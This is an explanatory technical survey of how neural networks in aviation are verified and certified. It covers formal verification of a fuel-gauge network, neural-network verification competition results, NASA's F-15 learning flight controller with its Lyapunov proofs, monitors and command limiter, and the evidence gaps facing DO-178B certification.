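Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a first calculation gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. If the algorithm splits the range into two boxes at 0, one term is always 0 in each box. The upper limit then falls to 1 in both boxes, which proves the bound for every input.

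### The fuel gauge again, in 2022

Sidrane and colleagues returned to the fuel gauge with a different method. Their model of the tank, similar to one of Zakrzewski's, calculated the readings of nine pressure sensors and the acceleration in three directions. The network had 12 inputs, three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 12 ReLU neurons, and about 3,300 parameters.

They turned the sensors and the network into a single optimisation problem, a mixed-integer linear program. It asks for the largest value of some quantity, here the error in the fuel estimate, subject to linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron t = ReLU(s), where s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints are

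t ≥ 0, t ≥ s, t ≤ uz, t ≤ s − l(1 − z), with z = 0 or 1.

The constraints force t to equal s when z is 1 and to equal 0 when z is 0. The solver can therefore consider both states of every neuron and rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one.

The sensor model also contained curves, such as sines and cosines. Sidrane and colleagues enclosed each curve between straight-line segments above and below it. The program then allows everything the original model allows and slightly more, so its maximum error is never lower than the original model's. Sound abstraction in model checking uses the same principle.

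The method does not generally need a grid, but the fuel gauge problem had one because the tank's shape was available only as tables calculated from a computer design. These tables divided the problem into 7,488 cells. Preparing the constraints separately for every cell would have taken days, so the researchers prepared them once for the whole range and reused them. They also took random samples in each cell and gave the solver the worst error they found as a lower bound on the maximum error, which sped up the work by as much as 16%. The verification took 1.52 hours on 148 processor cores.

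The largest proved limit on the error was about 15%, and in most cells the limit was between 5% and 10%. Random testing had found much smaller maximum errors, even with 63,000 samples for each range of fuel mass. To check whether the proof was too cautious, the researchers ran the solver's worst cases through the original model of the sensors. The errors there were almost as large as the proved limits, so random testing had missed large errors. The researchers suggested that the network might need retraining, and the map of errors showed where more training data could help.

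The proof assumes that each of the 12 noise values stays within three standard deviations. This holds in 99.73% of cases for one sensor but only 0.9973¹² = 96.81% for all 12 together. In the remaining 3.19%, the error could exceed the proven bound. The researchers also said that the method could not handle networks with more than a million parameters.

### Larger networks and the competitions of 2025 and 2026

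Other tools can now answer some questions about networks far larger than that. In an annual competition, tools are given networks and properties and must prove each property or find a counterexample within a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the winner was α,β-CROWN, which uses a graphics processor to calculate bounds on each layer's values and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. Its bounds are linear functions of the inputs, which preserve some of the relationships that simple intervals lose.

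It won again in 2026, when it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gave detailed results. The table shows how it performed on four of the benchmarks:

| Task of the networks | Parameters | Inputs | Properties | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
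| Advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | Ten requirements for the advice | 139 | 47 |
| Predict the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Limits on the prediction and on how it responds to changed inputs | 45 | 17 |
| Make predictions for computer systems, such as where a record is in a database | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | Limits on the error, or a larger output for a larger input | 194 | 0 |
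| Classify photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 | The classification stays the same when certain pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 |

The tool settled every question in these four benchmarks. Progress is clearest on the collision-avoidance networks. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

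The photograph network is more than 40,000 times as large as the 2022 fuel gauge, but its proofs are much narrower. Each one covers only small changes to one image, whereas a proof for a fuel gauge has to cover every state of the tank. The database networks are a closer comparison because their proofs can bound the prediction error over a range of inputs, much as Zakrzewski's did.

Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. One 2026 benchmark used image classifiers trained to resist small changes. It included questions that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and in the competition the tool settled only 38 of the 60 questions. For a set of traffic-sign networks, the tool found 36 counterexamples but proved none of the 45 properties.

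AI is also making these tools easier to build. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It came second in 2026, settling 3,108 questions in the main track with no penalties for wrong answers. The winner received one penalty in that track, and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, received 94. Each penalty was 15 times the points earned for a correct answer.

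These mistakes matter because a user normally has to trust the tool when it reports that a property holds, although a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. AutoFilter's designers handled the same problem by having a separate program check the proofs, and the competition's organisers hope to require proofs eventually too.

Many verification methods treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round numbers, and different software can round them differently. Ladner and colleagues noted that a counterexample very close to the limit may therefore be valid on one system and invalid on another. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the aircraft needs.

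In the competition, tools check each network as a fixed function, which suits a gauge that only reports a number. A network that steers an aircraft also affects its own later inputs, so bounding each output does not by itself show that the aircraft will stay under control. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a sister competition for such cases, in which tools must verify the network together with the system it controls.

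## Neural networks that learn in flight: the F-15 experiments

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to help a pilot keep control after damage that the designers had not anticipated, such as a jammed control surface. It contained a neural network that kept learning in flight and, in its second version, helped to steer the aircraft. Both features made it harder to verify than a fuel-gauge network, which only outputs a number and whose weights stay fixed in use.

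The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B, based at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California. It had canards, small wings ahead of the main ones. The software could make the undamaged aircraft fly like a damaged one by moving the canards incorrectly or freezing one half of the tail.

There was little guidance on how to check such a system. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), a guide written for NASA, concentrated on networks trained before flight and left most questions about online learning to research still under way.

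### The first generation: learning without control

An aircraft's controller needs to know, for example, how strongly a given movement of the tail will pitch the nose. Engineers call such numbers stability and control derivatives. The first generation of the system handled them with four components:

- A pre-trained network supplied the derivatives for the current flight condition. According to NASA, it learned them from wind-tunnel data before the flight and then stayed fixed.
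- An estimator calculated the actual derivatives from the aircraft's movements in flight.
- An online network learned the differences between the two sets of values, so that it could recall them whenever the aircraft returned to a similar condition.
- A conventional controller used the derivatives to turn the pilot's inputs into commands.

Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* describes flights in the summer of 2003 that tested the learning passively. The aircraft recorded the online network's output, but the controller did not use it.

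The developers had mistakenly trained the pre-trained network on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft's nozzles were round. They realised this only after test flights in 1999 in which the aircraft handled poorly in pitch. When the project resumed in 2001, they left the mistake in place to see whether the learning components would detect it.

The estimates largely agreed. In two automatic manoeuvres, the estimator put the error in one important derivative, the effect of the angle of attack on pitching, at 0.0025 and 0.0024, more than half the derivative's original value. Other estimates were less consistent; one was 0.0017 and then 0.0030.

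Williams then put the estimated corrections into a simulation, which matched the flight data more closely than before. Two standard methods predicted that the aircraft would have handled better with the corrections. The flights provided evidence of the error, but the improvement in handling appeared only in simulation. Because the simulation used averages from the estimator instead of the online network's own output, it is weak evidence that the network could safely have taken part in control.

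### The second generation: correcting the commands

The second generation, which first flew in early 2006, had no estimator. A reference model calculated how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the pilot's input. A conventional controller then worked out the necessary control movements from a simple model of the undamaged aircraft and used fixed feedback to correct small errors. The network added its own correction to these commands 80 times a second.

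There were separate networks for pitch, roll and yaw, with between six and ten inputs each. The correction was a weighted sum of the inputs, which included the pilot's commands and the current errors. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues, in *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft*, gave the rule for changing the weights. For a single weight w with input β, it is

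Δw = −G(eβ + L|e|w)Δt,

where e measures how far the aircraft is from the reference model's response. G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weight back towards zero so that it does not grow too large.

If the left half of the tail jams, the aircraft pitches only half as much as it should when the pilot pulls the stick back, and it also starts to roll. The system can correct both errors without identifying what failed. The pitch error appears with every pitch command, so the rule changes the weight on that command until the aircraft pitches more. In the roll network, the rule changes the weight on the pitch command until the network's output cancels the roll.

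In simulations with half of the tail jammed, Burken and colleagues found that a roll command disturbed the aircraft's vertical acceleration about 40% less when the networks were on. They also warned that learning too fast could produce sudden large corrections, because a network weight may spike or change sign before it settles.

### A stability proof for a learning controller

Engineers can try to rule out such behaviour with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity. If this quantity never increases, the system is stable. A learning controller much simpler than the F-15's illustrates the method.

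Let x be the aircraft's deviation from the desired response, and x′ its rate of change. Suppose that

x′ = ax + u,

where u is the control and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, the deviation grows unless the controller acts. The controller does not know a, so it uses an adjustable number b in its place:

u = −kx − bx, with b′ = gx².

Both k and g are positive. The first equation pushes x back towards zero, and the second increases b whenever x is not zero. Substituting for u gives x′ = (a − b − k)x.

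Now take the Lyapunov function

V = x²/2 + (a − b)²/(2g).

The first term measures the deviation and the second measures how wrong b is. The rate of change of V is

V′ = xx′ − (a − b)b′/g = (a − b − k)x² − (a − b)x² = −kx².

The unknown constant a has cancelled out, so the proof works for any value of a. V can never increase, so neither x nor b can grow without limit. V also keeps falling as long as x is not zero, and since V cannot fall below zero, x must approach zero.

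It does not show that b reaches a. Once x is zero, b stops changing, whatever its value. Nor does it show how soon x becomes small, or guarantee that x will not first grow to a dangerous size. Take a = 3 and k = 1, and start with x = 1 and b = 0. The equations then give the following results for three learning speeds:

| g | Largest deviation | Time of largest deviation | Final value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
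| 0.01 | 20.0 | 1.84 s | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.65 s | 4.2 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.02 s | 12.2 |

The same proof covers all three rows. With slow learning, the deviation grows to 20 times its initial size before it shrinks, which an aircraft might not survive. Fast learning almost prevents this growth but leaves b at four times the true value of a. The controller then reacts very strongly to any deviation, which could make a real aircraft oscillate because it has delays that the equations leave out.

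If gusts and sensor errors keep x from settling at zero, gx² stays positive and b rises indefinitely. The F-15's designers therefore added the L term, along with dead zones that stopped the networks from learning when errors were small. These measures make a real controller safer, but they change the equations, so the simple proof no longer applies directly.

### From the simple proof to the F-15

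The second generation drew on earlier work by Rolf Rysdyk and Anthony Calise. Their paper *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities* (2005) used Lyapunov analysis to derive learning rules for a similar controller. The rules guarantee boundedness, meaning that the errors and weights stay within some limit. This is weaker than guaranteeing that the errors shrink to zero.

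In work published from 2003 onward, researchers at West Virginia University used Lyapunov functions to prove that a network's learning converges. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, applied the approach to three types of network, including those used in both generations of the F-15 system. The proofs guarantee that a network converges within a limited time, but only if the data it learns from do not vary.

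In flight the data vary constantly. The pilot manoeuvres, the speed changes, and each correction from the network affects the next sensor readings. In the simple example, it is as if a kept changing while b was still adjusting. A single jump in a, such as a sudden jam, raises V only once before it falls again, but if a keeps changing, V may never settle. For changing data, Yerramalla relied on monitors instead of proofs, and treated stability as a "heuristic measure of correctness".

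NASA's reports differ on how much the project had proved. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) states that a Lyapunov proof guaranteed limits on both the error and the weights. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009), presented at a conference three months earlier, states that the project tried to prove stability by Lyapunov methods but that the result "was not conclusive". Probably the proof covered the idealised design, and the project could not extend it to the system that flew, with its dead zones, limits and possible computer faults. The project did not rely on the proof for safety.

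A computer can do part of the work of finding a proof. In 2010, Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, analysed a model of the kind of controller used in the second generation. The user supplies a template for the Lyapunov function with some numbers left blank, and a solver looks for values that make the proof work. For the simple controller, the template could be

V = px² + q(a − b)², with p and q positive.

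Its rate of change is

V′ = −2pkx² + 2(p − qg)(a − b)x².

The difference a − b could be large and either positive or negative, so V′ is guaranteed never to be positive only if p = qg. Choosing p = 1/2 gives the function used above. Anyone can check the result by differentiating the function, without trusting the solver.

Tiwari treated the damage as an unknown input and used templates for both the assumptions and the conclusion. The method still verifies a model, and the models have to be small. According to Tiwari, even five variables were sometimes too many for the automatic tools of the time. Tiwari also noted that an adaptive controller can excite motions that the model leaves out, and cited the 1967 crash of the X-15 rocket plane as an example.

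### Error bars on the network's output

If a proof cannot cover every flight, software can still estimate how far to trust the network at each moment. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* presented the Confidence Tool, which puts error bars around the network's output. The tool uses Bayesian statistics to work out, from the training data so far, which other weights are also plausible and how much the output would vary among them. The error bars are narrow if all these weights would give nearly the same output.

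The error bars are meant to contain the correct value with 95% probability. The tool calculates them by treating the errors as normally distributed, so that 95% lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Suppose that 90% of errors are actually zero and the rest are split equally between 1 and −1. The standard deviation is then about 0.32 and the error bars extend to ±0.62, so 10% of the errors fall outside them, twice the intended 5%. Damage could well produce errors like these, which are usually small but occasionally large.

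Gupta and Schumann tested the tool in a simulation of the F-15, with a pilot command 1.5 seconds into each run. With no failure, the error bars widened slightly while the network adapted and then narrowed. When a control surface jammed, the network had to make a much larger correction and the error bars became much wider. In the worst case, the aircraft was close to losing stability, the network's output swung up and down, and the error bars were very wide. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues later simulated a canard failure with the second-generation controller. The error bars widened after the failure and narrowed as the network learned from further pilot commands.

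These simulations show that the error bars respond sensibly to failures, but not that they contain the correct value 95% of the time. Even if they did, the correct value would fall outside them for 5% of the outputs, an average of four every second at 80 updates a second.

Narrow error bars can also be misleading, because the tool cannot distinguish a local optimum from a global one. Training may stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error, although a quite different set of weights (the global optimum) would work better. The tool examines weights near the current ones. If the error rises steeply around the local optimum, few of those weights are plausible and the error bars will be narrow, even though better weights exist elsewhere. This is a problem for networks with hidden layers, which the tool could also handle. The second-generation networks were simple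 weighted sums, so for a fixed set of data, any local optimum of their squared error is also global.

### Detecting unfamiliar data

A network can also go wrong because its input is unlike anything it has learned from. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues built a detector for such input. They designed it to need only examples of normal flight, because nobody can collect examples of every possible failure.

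It treats each set of readings as a point in space and finds the smallest sphere that contains all the normal points. If the sphere has centre c and radius R, a new point z counts as familiar when

‖z − c‖² ≤ R².

Normal data rarely form a sphere, so the method first transforms the points. A sphere around the transformed points can correspond to an irregular boundary around the original ones. Engineers can also set the boundary further out, which gives fewer false alarms but misses more unusual points.

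Liu and colleagues drew the boundary around 800 points from 40 seconds of simulated normal flight, then tested the detector on two simulated failures. In one, half of the tail jammed at 3 degrees, and in the other, the aircraft lost half of its right aileron. The detector's measure of unfamiliarity rose after both failures, and rose more after the aileron damage, the more severe of the two. The tests used the first-generation online network, which never controlled the aircraft in the 2003 flights.

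Unfamiliar data are not necessarily dangerous. Forty seconds of flight cover few of the conditions that a healthy aircraft meets, so a detector based on them could react to an ordinary change of speed or height. If it blocked all unfamiliar data, the network could never learn about the damage it was supposed to correct for. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (Liu, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) therefore uses the size and duration of a disturbance to separate brief disturbances, which the network should ignore, from lasting failures, which it should learn from. This makes the filter more useful, but waiting to see whether a disturbance lasts delays the response to a real failure.

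The group also monitored the learning with four quantities similar to Lyapunov functions, which measured how well the network's internal map matched the incoming data. These values spiked when the tail jammed and fell almost to zero within about 50 updates, or 2.5 seconds, but took longer to fall after the aileron damage. The network's output is unreliable until they fall, and the pilot may need help most during that time. Low values mean the network has fitted its data, but they do not prove that the aircraft is under control.

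In *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, Liu (2005) added a score for each output, which could show that the network had seen too little data of that kind or had not learned it well enough.

### Limiting the network's commands

For the flights, the project relied on limiting what the network could do. The main flight control system had four redundant computers, but the network ran on a separate computer with no backup. Burken and Larson therefore assumed that its signals could go "hard over" at any moment, jumping to an extreme value and staying there, whether because of bad learning, a programming error or a broken circuit.

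The pilots required that switching the network off never change the aircraft's acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways. The engineers also wanted to keep the load on the structure within 80% of its design limit. Their original monitor switched the network off when the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, angles and accelerations. In a simulated hard-over in pitch, the monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor did not trigger.

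The solution was a "floating limiter", which monitored the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It kept a moving window around the command. The command could change at any speed inside the window, but the window could move only slowly. If the command reached the edge, the limiter held it there, stopped the network from learning and started a timer. If the command was still at the edge when the timer ran out, the conventional controller took over.

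In pitch, before any failure, the window setting was 52 degrees per second squared, and the window could move by only 1 degree per second squared each second. If the window extends 52 units either side of a steady command of zero and the command suddenly jumps to its maximum, the limiter lets through 52 units at once. The edge moves by only 0.1 units in the next tenth of a second, and then the limiter switches the network off. A command that moves rapidly back and forth within the window passes unchanged.

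With the floating limiter, the simulated hard-over peaked at about 2.3 g instead of 10.5 g. The limit on the command follows from the limiter's design, but the effect on the aircraft comes from simulation. To test the limiter, Larson and colleagues simulated demanding manoeuvres, inserting a hard-over at a different half-second in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. In one case without the limiter, the predicted load on the forward fuselage was more than twice the design limit. The project did not fly any combination that exceeded the 80% limit unless further analysis showed it was safe.

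There was good evidence that the simulation was realistic. When Larson and colleagues fed it the pilot's recorded inputs from a flight with a simulated tail failure, the angles and rotation rates it predicted closely matched those of the actual flight.

A strict limiter can also interfere with useful corrections, because serious damage may require a large and lasting change. The engineers let the window move faster after a failure, but in some simulations of the largest failures the limiter still switched the network off almost immediately. Burken and Larson report that it switched the networks off 14 times in flight. That count alone does not show how many of the shutoffs prevented dangerous commands rather than interrupting helpful ones.

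The limiter also depended on a safe controller to fall back on. The F-15 was not really damaged, so its conventional controller could always fly it. On an aircraft with real damage, the conventional controller might not be able to do so, and switching off the network could be more dangerous than leaving it on.

### The flights of 2006

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, reported on flights from early 2006 in which the software froze the left half of the tail. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold their position. The scale runs from 1, which is excellent, to 10, which means loss of control. With no failure and the networks off, both pilots gave a rating of 2. With the tail frozen, the ratings were:

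| Position of frozen surface | Pilot | Networks off | Networks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A | 5, then 3 on a later date | 3 |
| Normal | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° away from normal | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° away from normal | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° away from normal | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° away from normal | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The networks did not consistently improve the ratings. The pilots generally found that the aircraft responded better in pitch, and in one of pilot A's tests the networks reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%. But in two tests pilot B experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response sustained the oscillation.

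The failure was also less of a handicap than the project had expected. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 without help from the networks, apparently because the pilot had learned to fly with the failure. With so few tests and only two pilots, the effect of the networks is hard to separate from that of practice.

To find the cause of the oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. The main cause was a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch network. It reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled the aircraft, as intended, but it also distorted the roll response. In the model, changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5 restored a normal response.

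The dead zone had prevented the learning rule from making this change. The designers had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. The roll errors stayed below that threshold even during the oscillation, so the roll network learned nothing from them. A smaller dead zone might have solved the problem but would have made the network more sensitive to unimportant errors.

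A proof that the errors stay bounded would not have ruled out this oscillation, because the errors were small. Their effect on a pilot trying to correct them made the aircraft hard to fly, and the flights revealed this in a way the earlier simulations had not.

### Learning the right values

Newer Lyapunov proofs cover deep networks that learn while they control a system. These proofs can guarantee that the system follows its intended path safely, but usually not that the network's weights reach the right values. Concurrent learning, which trains on stored measurements as well as current ones, can guarantee that too.

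In the simple example, suppose the controller has stored a moment when x = 2, u = −5 and x′ = 1. Since x′ = ax + u, these numbers reveal that a = (1 + 5)/2 = 3. Write xₛ, uₛ and xₛ′ for the stored values, and add a term to the learning rule:

b′ = gx² + gcxₛ(xₛ′ − uₛ − bxₛ), with c positive.

Because xₛ′ − uₛ = axₛ, the new term equals gcxₛ²(a − b), which always moves b towards a. The Lyapunov function from before now gives

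V′ = −kx² − cxₛ²(a − b)².

V keeps falling until x is zero and b equals a. The proof also shows that with k = 1, g = 1 and c = 0.25, V falls at least as fast as e⁻²ᵗ. If x again starts at 1 and b at 0, the deviation must be below 0.16 after three seconds.

The stored measurement must be accurate and describe the aircraft's current state. A measurement taken before the damage pulls b towards the old value of a. A controller for a damaged aircraft would therefore have to detect the change and replace its stored data, which again requires distinguishing a lasting failure from a passing disturbance.

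SafeAdapt, a 2026 method, offers a different guarantee by keeping each weight within a range proved to be safe. The F-15's weights also had limits, but those limits did not guarantee good handling, and the learning rule produced the roll oscillation while the weights stayed within them. SafeAdapt's proof, however, requires a finite list of states, whereas an aircraft moves through a continuous range of states and its pilot reacts to what the controller does.

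## Certifying learning software for aircraft: the rules and the missing evidence

NASA could fly learning networks on the F-15 because it was a research aircraft and a limiter restricted what the networks could do. An airliner needs certification, a regulator's formal acceptance of the aircraft and its software. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2005 it judged software by DO-178B, a 1992 standard from RTCA, an association of aviation organisations.

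Jacklin (2008) explained in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that the FAA accepted other ways of showing compliance but had not defined any, so developers generally treated DO-178B as compulsory. The standard made no special provision for software that learns.

### What DO-178B asked for

DO-178B described the processes for developing software, with stricter rules where a failure would do more harm. Level A was for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E for software with no effect on safety. Developers had to write requirements precise enough to test, plan the tests before writing code, and trace each requirement to the code that implemented it. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2005), Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues emphasised that software in service must also behave as it did during testing.

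Developers also had to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's logic the tests exercise. The strictest measure requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take a simplified version of the A320's spoiler logic: extend the spoilers if both landing gears carry a load, or if the wheels are turning. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

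| Test | Left gear loaded | Right gear loaded | Wheels turning | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Extend |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay shut |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay shut |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Extend |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left gear, tests 1 and 3 only in the right gear, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheels. If a programmer had written "either gear" instead of "both gears", tests 2 and 3 would fail.

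This measure provides almost no information about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) explained in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that machine learning developers infer a function from data instead of coding it from requirements. The code is mostly a fixed series of multiplications and additions, and every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues noted that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage even if the network is wrong for most other inputs. Traceability is also weaker because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

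Jacklin reviewed 25 items that DO-178B called for and judged six of them harder to provide for controllers that adapt in flight than for ordinary software. Four concerned requirements and tests, and the other two were the overall certification plan and the records of development. Traceability was not among the six. The two papers probably differ because Jacklin was considering the learning algorithm, which is ordinary code written to meet a requirement, rather than the weights it learns, which are much harder to trace.

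Requirements for an adaptive controller were hard to write because it is meant to handle damage that nobody can describe in advance. Engineers specify an ordinary controller partly by its gain margin, which measures how much more strongly it could react before becoming unstable. An adaptive controller keeps changing how strongly it reacts, so it has no single gain margin to specify.

### Whether adaptive software is deterministic

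To be certified, software must behave in service as it did in testing. Many engineers therefore thought that adaptive software could not be certified, because its behaviour changes if it keeps learning after the tests.

At a conference held by NASA and the FAA in July 2005, Santhanam replied that adaptive software is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing given the same inputs and starting state. This is true of learning rules that involve no randomness, and it lets engineers reproduce exactly what the software learned during a flight by replaying the recorded inputs.

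But the same starting state is hard to guarantee. Jacklin and colleagues pointed out that a controller may have to restart in flight, either because the computer reboots or because the pilot switches the learning on, and its state will then depend on the circumstances. A small difference can matter. Suppose learning adjusts a single weight w in small steps, each of which reduces the error

E = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w + 0.4.

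The result depends on where it starts:

| Starting weight | Final weight | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | −1.04 | 0.09 |

Both results are repeatable. In the first, the learning settles at a local optimum and never finds the much better solution on the other side. A tester who always started from 0.05 would not discover that the better solution exists.

The inputs will also differ, since no two flights have the same gusts and sensor noise. Santhanam's reply therefore shows that a test is repeatable, but not that its result is evidence about a flight with a different history, or that what the software learned is right.

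In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the FAA, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) decided to avoid the words "deterministic" and "nondeterministic". They reasoned that all physical systems have some randomness, and that a program with several threads can count as deterministic if its calculations always finish on time, even though their exact timing varies. They thought it more useful to ask whether engineers could understand, predict and verify the effect of the adaptation. For a system that learns in service, that requires knowing its learning history.

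### Five gaps in the evidence

Jacklin and colleagues accepted Santhanam's point but argued that the real problems were showing that learning converges to the right answer, does so fast enough, and remains stable while converging. Developers also needed adequate test coverage and some idea of how much confidence to place in a combination of tools.

Convergence was difficult partly because there may be more than one right answer. Suppose two sensors on a wing always give the same reading, x. A network that multiplies the readings by 1 and 3 and adds the results gives 4x, and so does one that uses 2 and 2. No amount of data from working sensors can distinguish the two. But if the first sensor fails and reads zero, the first network gives 3x and the second gives 2x.

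Good control can also make learning less accurate. Suppose a one-unit change in the controller's command changes the aircraft's response by 2, and sensor noise adds or subtracts up to 0.1. If the controller changes its command by one unit, the learner will estimate the effect at between 1.9 and 2.1. Once the aircraft is flying well, the controller may change its command by only 0.01. The measured response then changes by 0.02, plus or minus 0.1, and dividing by 0.01 gives an estimate between −8 and 12.

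Engineers could either stop the learning when errors were small, as the F-15's dead zones did, or add small deliberate movements so that the learner always had something to measure, though these movements make control less precise. Jacklin and colleagues considered such fixes very difficult to verify analytically.

Better training algorithms could also help. Homotopy methods, for example, follow a path through a series of related problems and can find several solutions where ordinary training finds one. But no method could show that a learner would reach the best solution under all operating conditions, and the Confidence Tool could not be used to determine whether the learner had reached it.

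A controller for a damaged aircraft may have only a few seconds to learn. Faster computers made more powerful algorithms practical, some of which learn more at each step. Engineers could also speed up learning by making each correction larger, but this tends to make the learning unstable. No general method could guarantee that learning would finish within a given time without assumptions about the starting state and the aircraft's behaviour.

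Engineers had well-established methods for assessing the stability of fixed controllers, but applying these to an adaptive controller meant freezing the learning and approximating the system with linear equations. Lyapunov proofs could cover the learning itself, but Jacklin and colleagues pointed out that these proofs gave neither the size of the error bound nor the time needed to reach it.

Simulation was therefore the main way to study all three problems, which made test coverage more important. Here too, the number of combinations to test grew quickly with the number of parameters. A tool called ANCT could run all the combinations within chosen ranges or take a random sample. Another, RASCLE, changed the parameters in whichever direction reduced stability fastest, to find unstable regions in fewer runs. RASCLE's search could miss an unstable region surrounded by stable ones, and neither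 tool could rule out such regions between the points it tried.

Model checking requires a finite model, so it suited the logic around a learner, such as the rules for switching it on. Rockwell Collins, for instance, had used the model checker NuSMV on the mode logic of a guidance system for business jets. The learning itself involves continuous quantities, which analysts had to round to a few values before model checking. If they rounded too coarsely, the model checker could miss important states.

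Jacklin and colleagues expected certification to need a combination of methods, since no single one was sufficient. They also warned that nobody knows how much more confidence to place in several methods than in one, a point Heimdahl had originally made about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently. Suppose three methods each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of faults will escape all three, but if they all miss the same faults, 10% will.

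Code generators did not close these gaps either. AutoFilter produced certification documents along with its proofs, and Eurocopter used a tool called SCADE to generate certifiable autopilot software for two helicopters. But regulators certify software only as part of a particular aircraft's equipment, so generated code still had to go through certification. A correctly generated learning algorithm may also still learn the wrong thing.

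### Judging a learner by its results

Menzies and Pecheur took a more empirical approach in their 2005 survey. They proposed five criteria that apply to any learning method: external validity, learning rate, anomaly detection, stability and readability.

External validity means that what the system has learned also works on data it has not seen. One program learned to predict how much work software projects would take. Its predictions fitted the training data with an R² of 0.82 (1 is a perfect fit), but on data from another project, R² was below 0.25.

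The standard way to check this is cross-validation. An analyst divides the examples into ten parts, trains the learner on nine and tests it on the tenth, repeating this until each part has served as the test once. The analyst then averages the errors. To compare several learners, the survey recommended running the whole procedure ten times, shuffling the examples each time, for 100 tests in total. These tests are not independent, since any two training sets from the same round share eight-ninths of their examples. This is probably why the survey advised treating the results as much weaker evidence in the statistical comparison than 100 independent tests would provide.

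A learning curve shows how accuracy changes as the learner receives more examples. Menzies and Pecheur trained the same learner on growing portions of six data sets, in 20 random orders, and tested it each time on the remaining examples. They found three patterns:

| Data sets | Learning curve | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Contact lenses, primary tumours | Results varied widely, or accuracy stayed below 40% | The learner needs more data |
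| Soybean diseases, hearing disorders | Accuracy rose sharply, then levelled off | There is enough data |
| Credit applications, breast cancer | Accuracy levelled off almost immediately | More data would not help |

The survey proposed that analysts predict the shape of this curve for an aircraft whose flaps have frozen and ask, "would the controller adapt fast enough to save the plane?" This is the same problem as Jacklin's speed of convergence, but a learning curve is based on averages from past data. The aircraft will go through only one sequence of events, which may be worse than the average and may involve damage that is not in the data.

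Cross-validation is limited in the same way. A model that makes no mistakes on 500 new examples could still have an error rate of several in a thousand. According to Jacklin, certifiers often want a failure rate below one in a billion for a system without a backup. Successive readings in flight data are also almost identical, so shuffling them puts near copies of the test examples into the training set, which makes the learner look better than it is. Testing on separate flights would be fairer, but there are far fewer flights than readings.

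The survey suggested checking for anomalies in both the data going into the learner and the conclusions coming out. Checking the conclusions could catch a strange result from data that looked normal. If either detector raised an alarm, the system might hand control to the pilot.

Stability here meant that repeated runs of the learner gave the same result, which is different from its meaning in control. In one comparison, a neural network usually reached the same conclusion in ten runs, while a method that evolved programs through random changes could give a different answer each time. A small change in the data can also lead some learners to produce a very different decision tree, so an engineer who has approved one tree cannot assume that the next will be similar.

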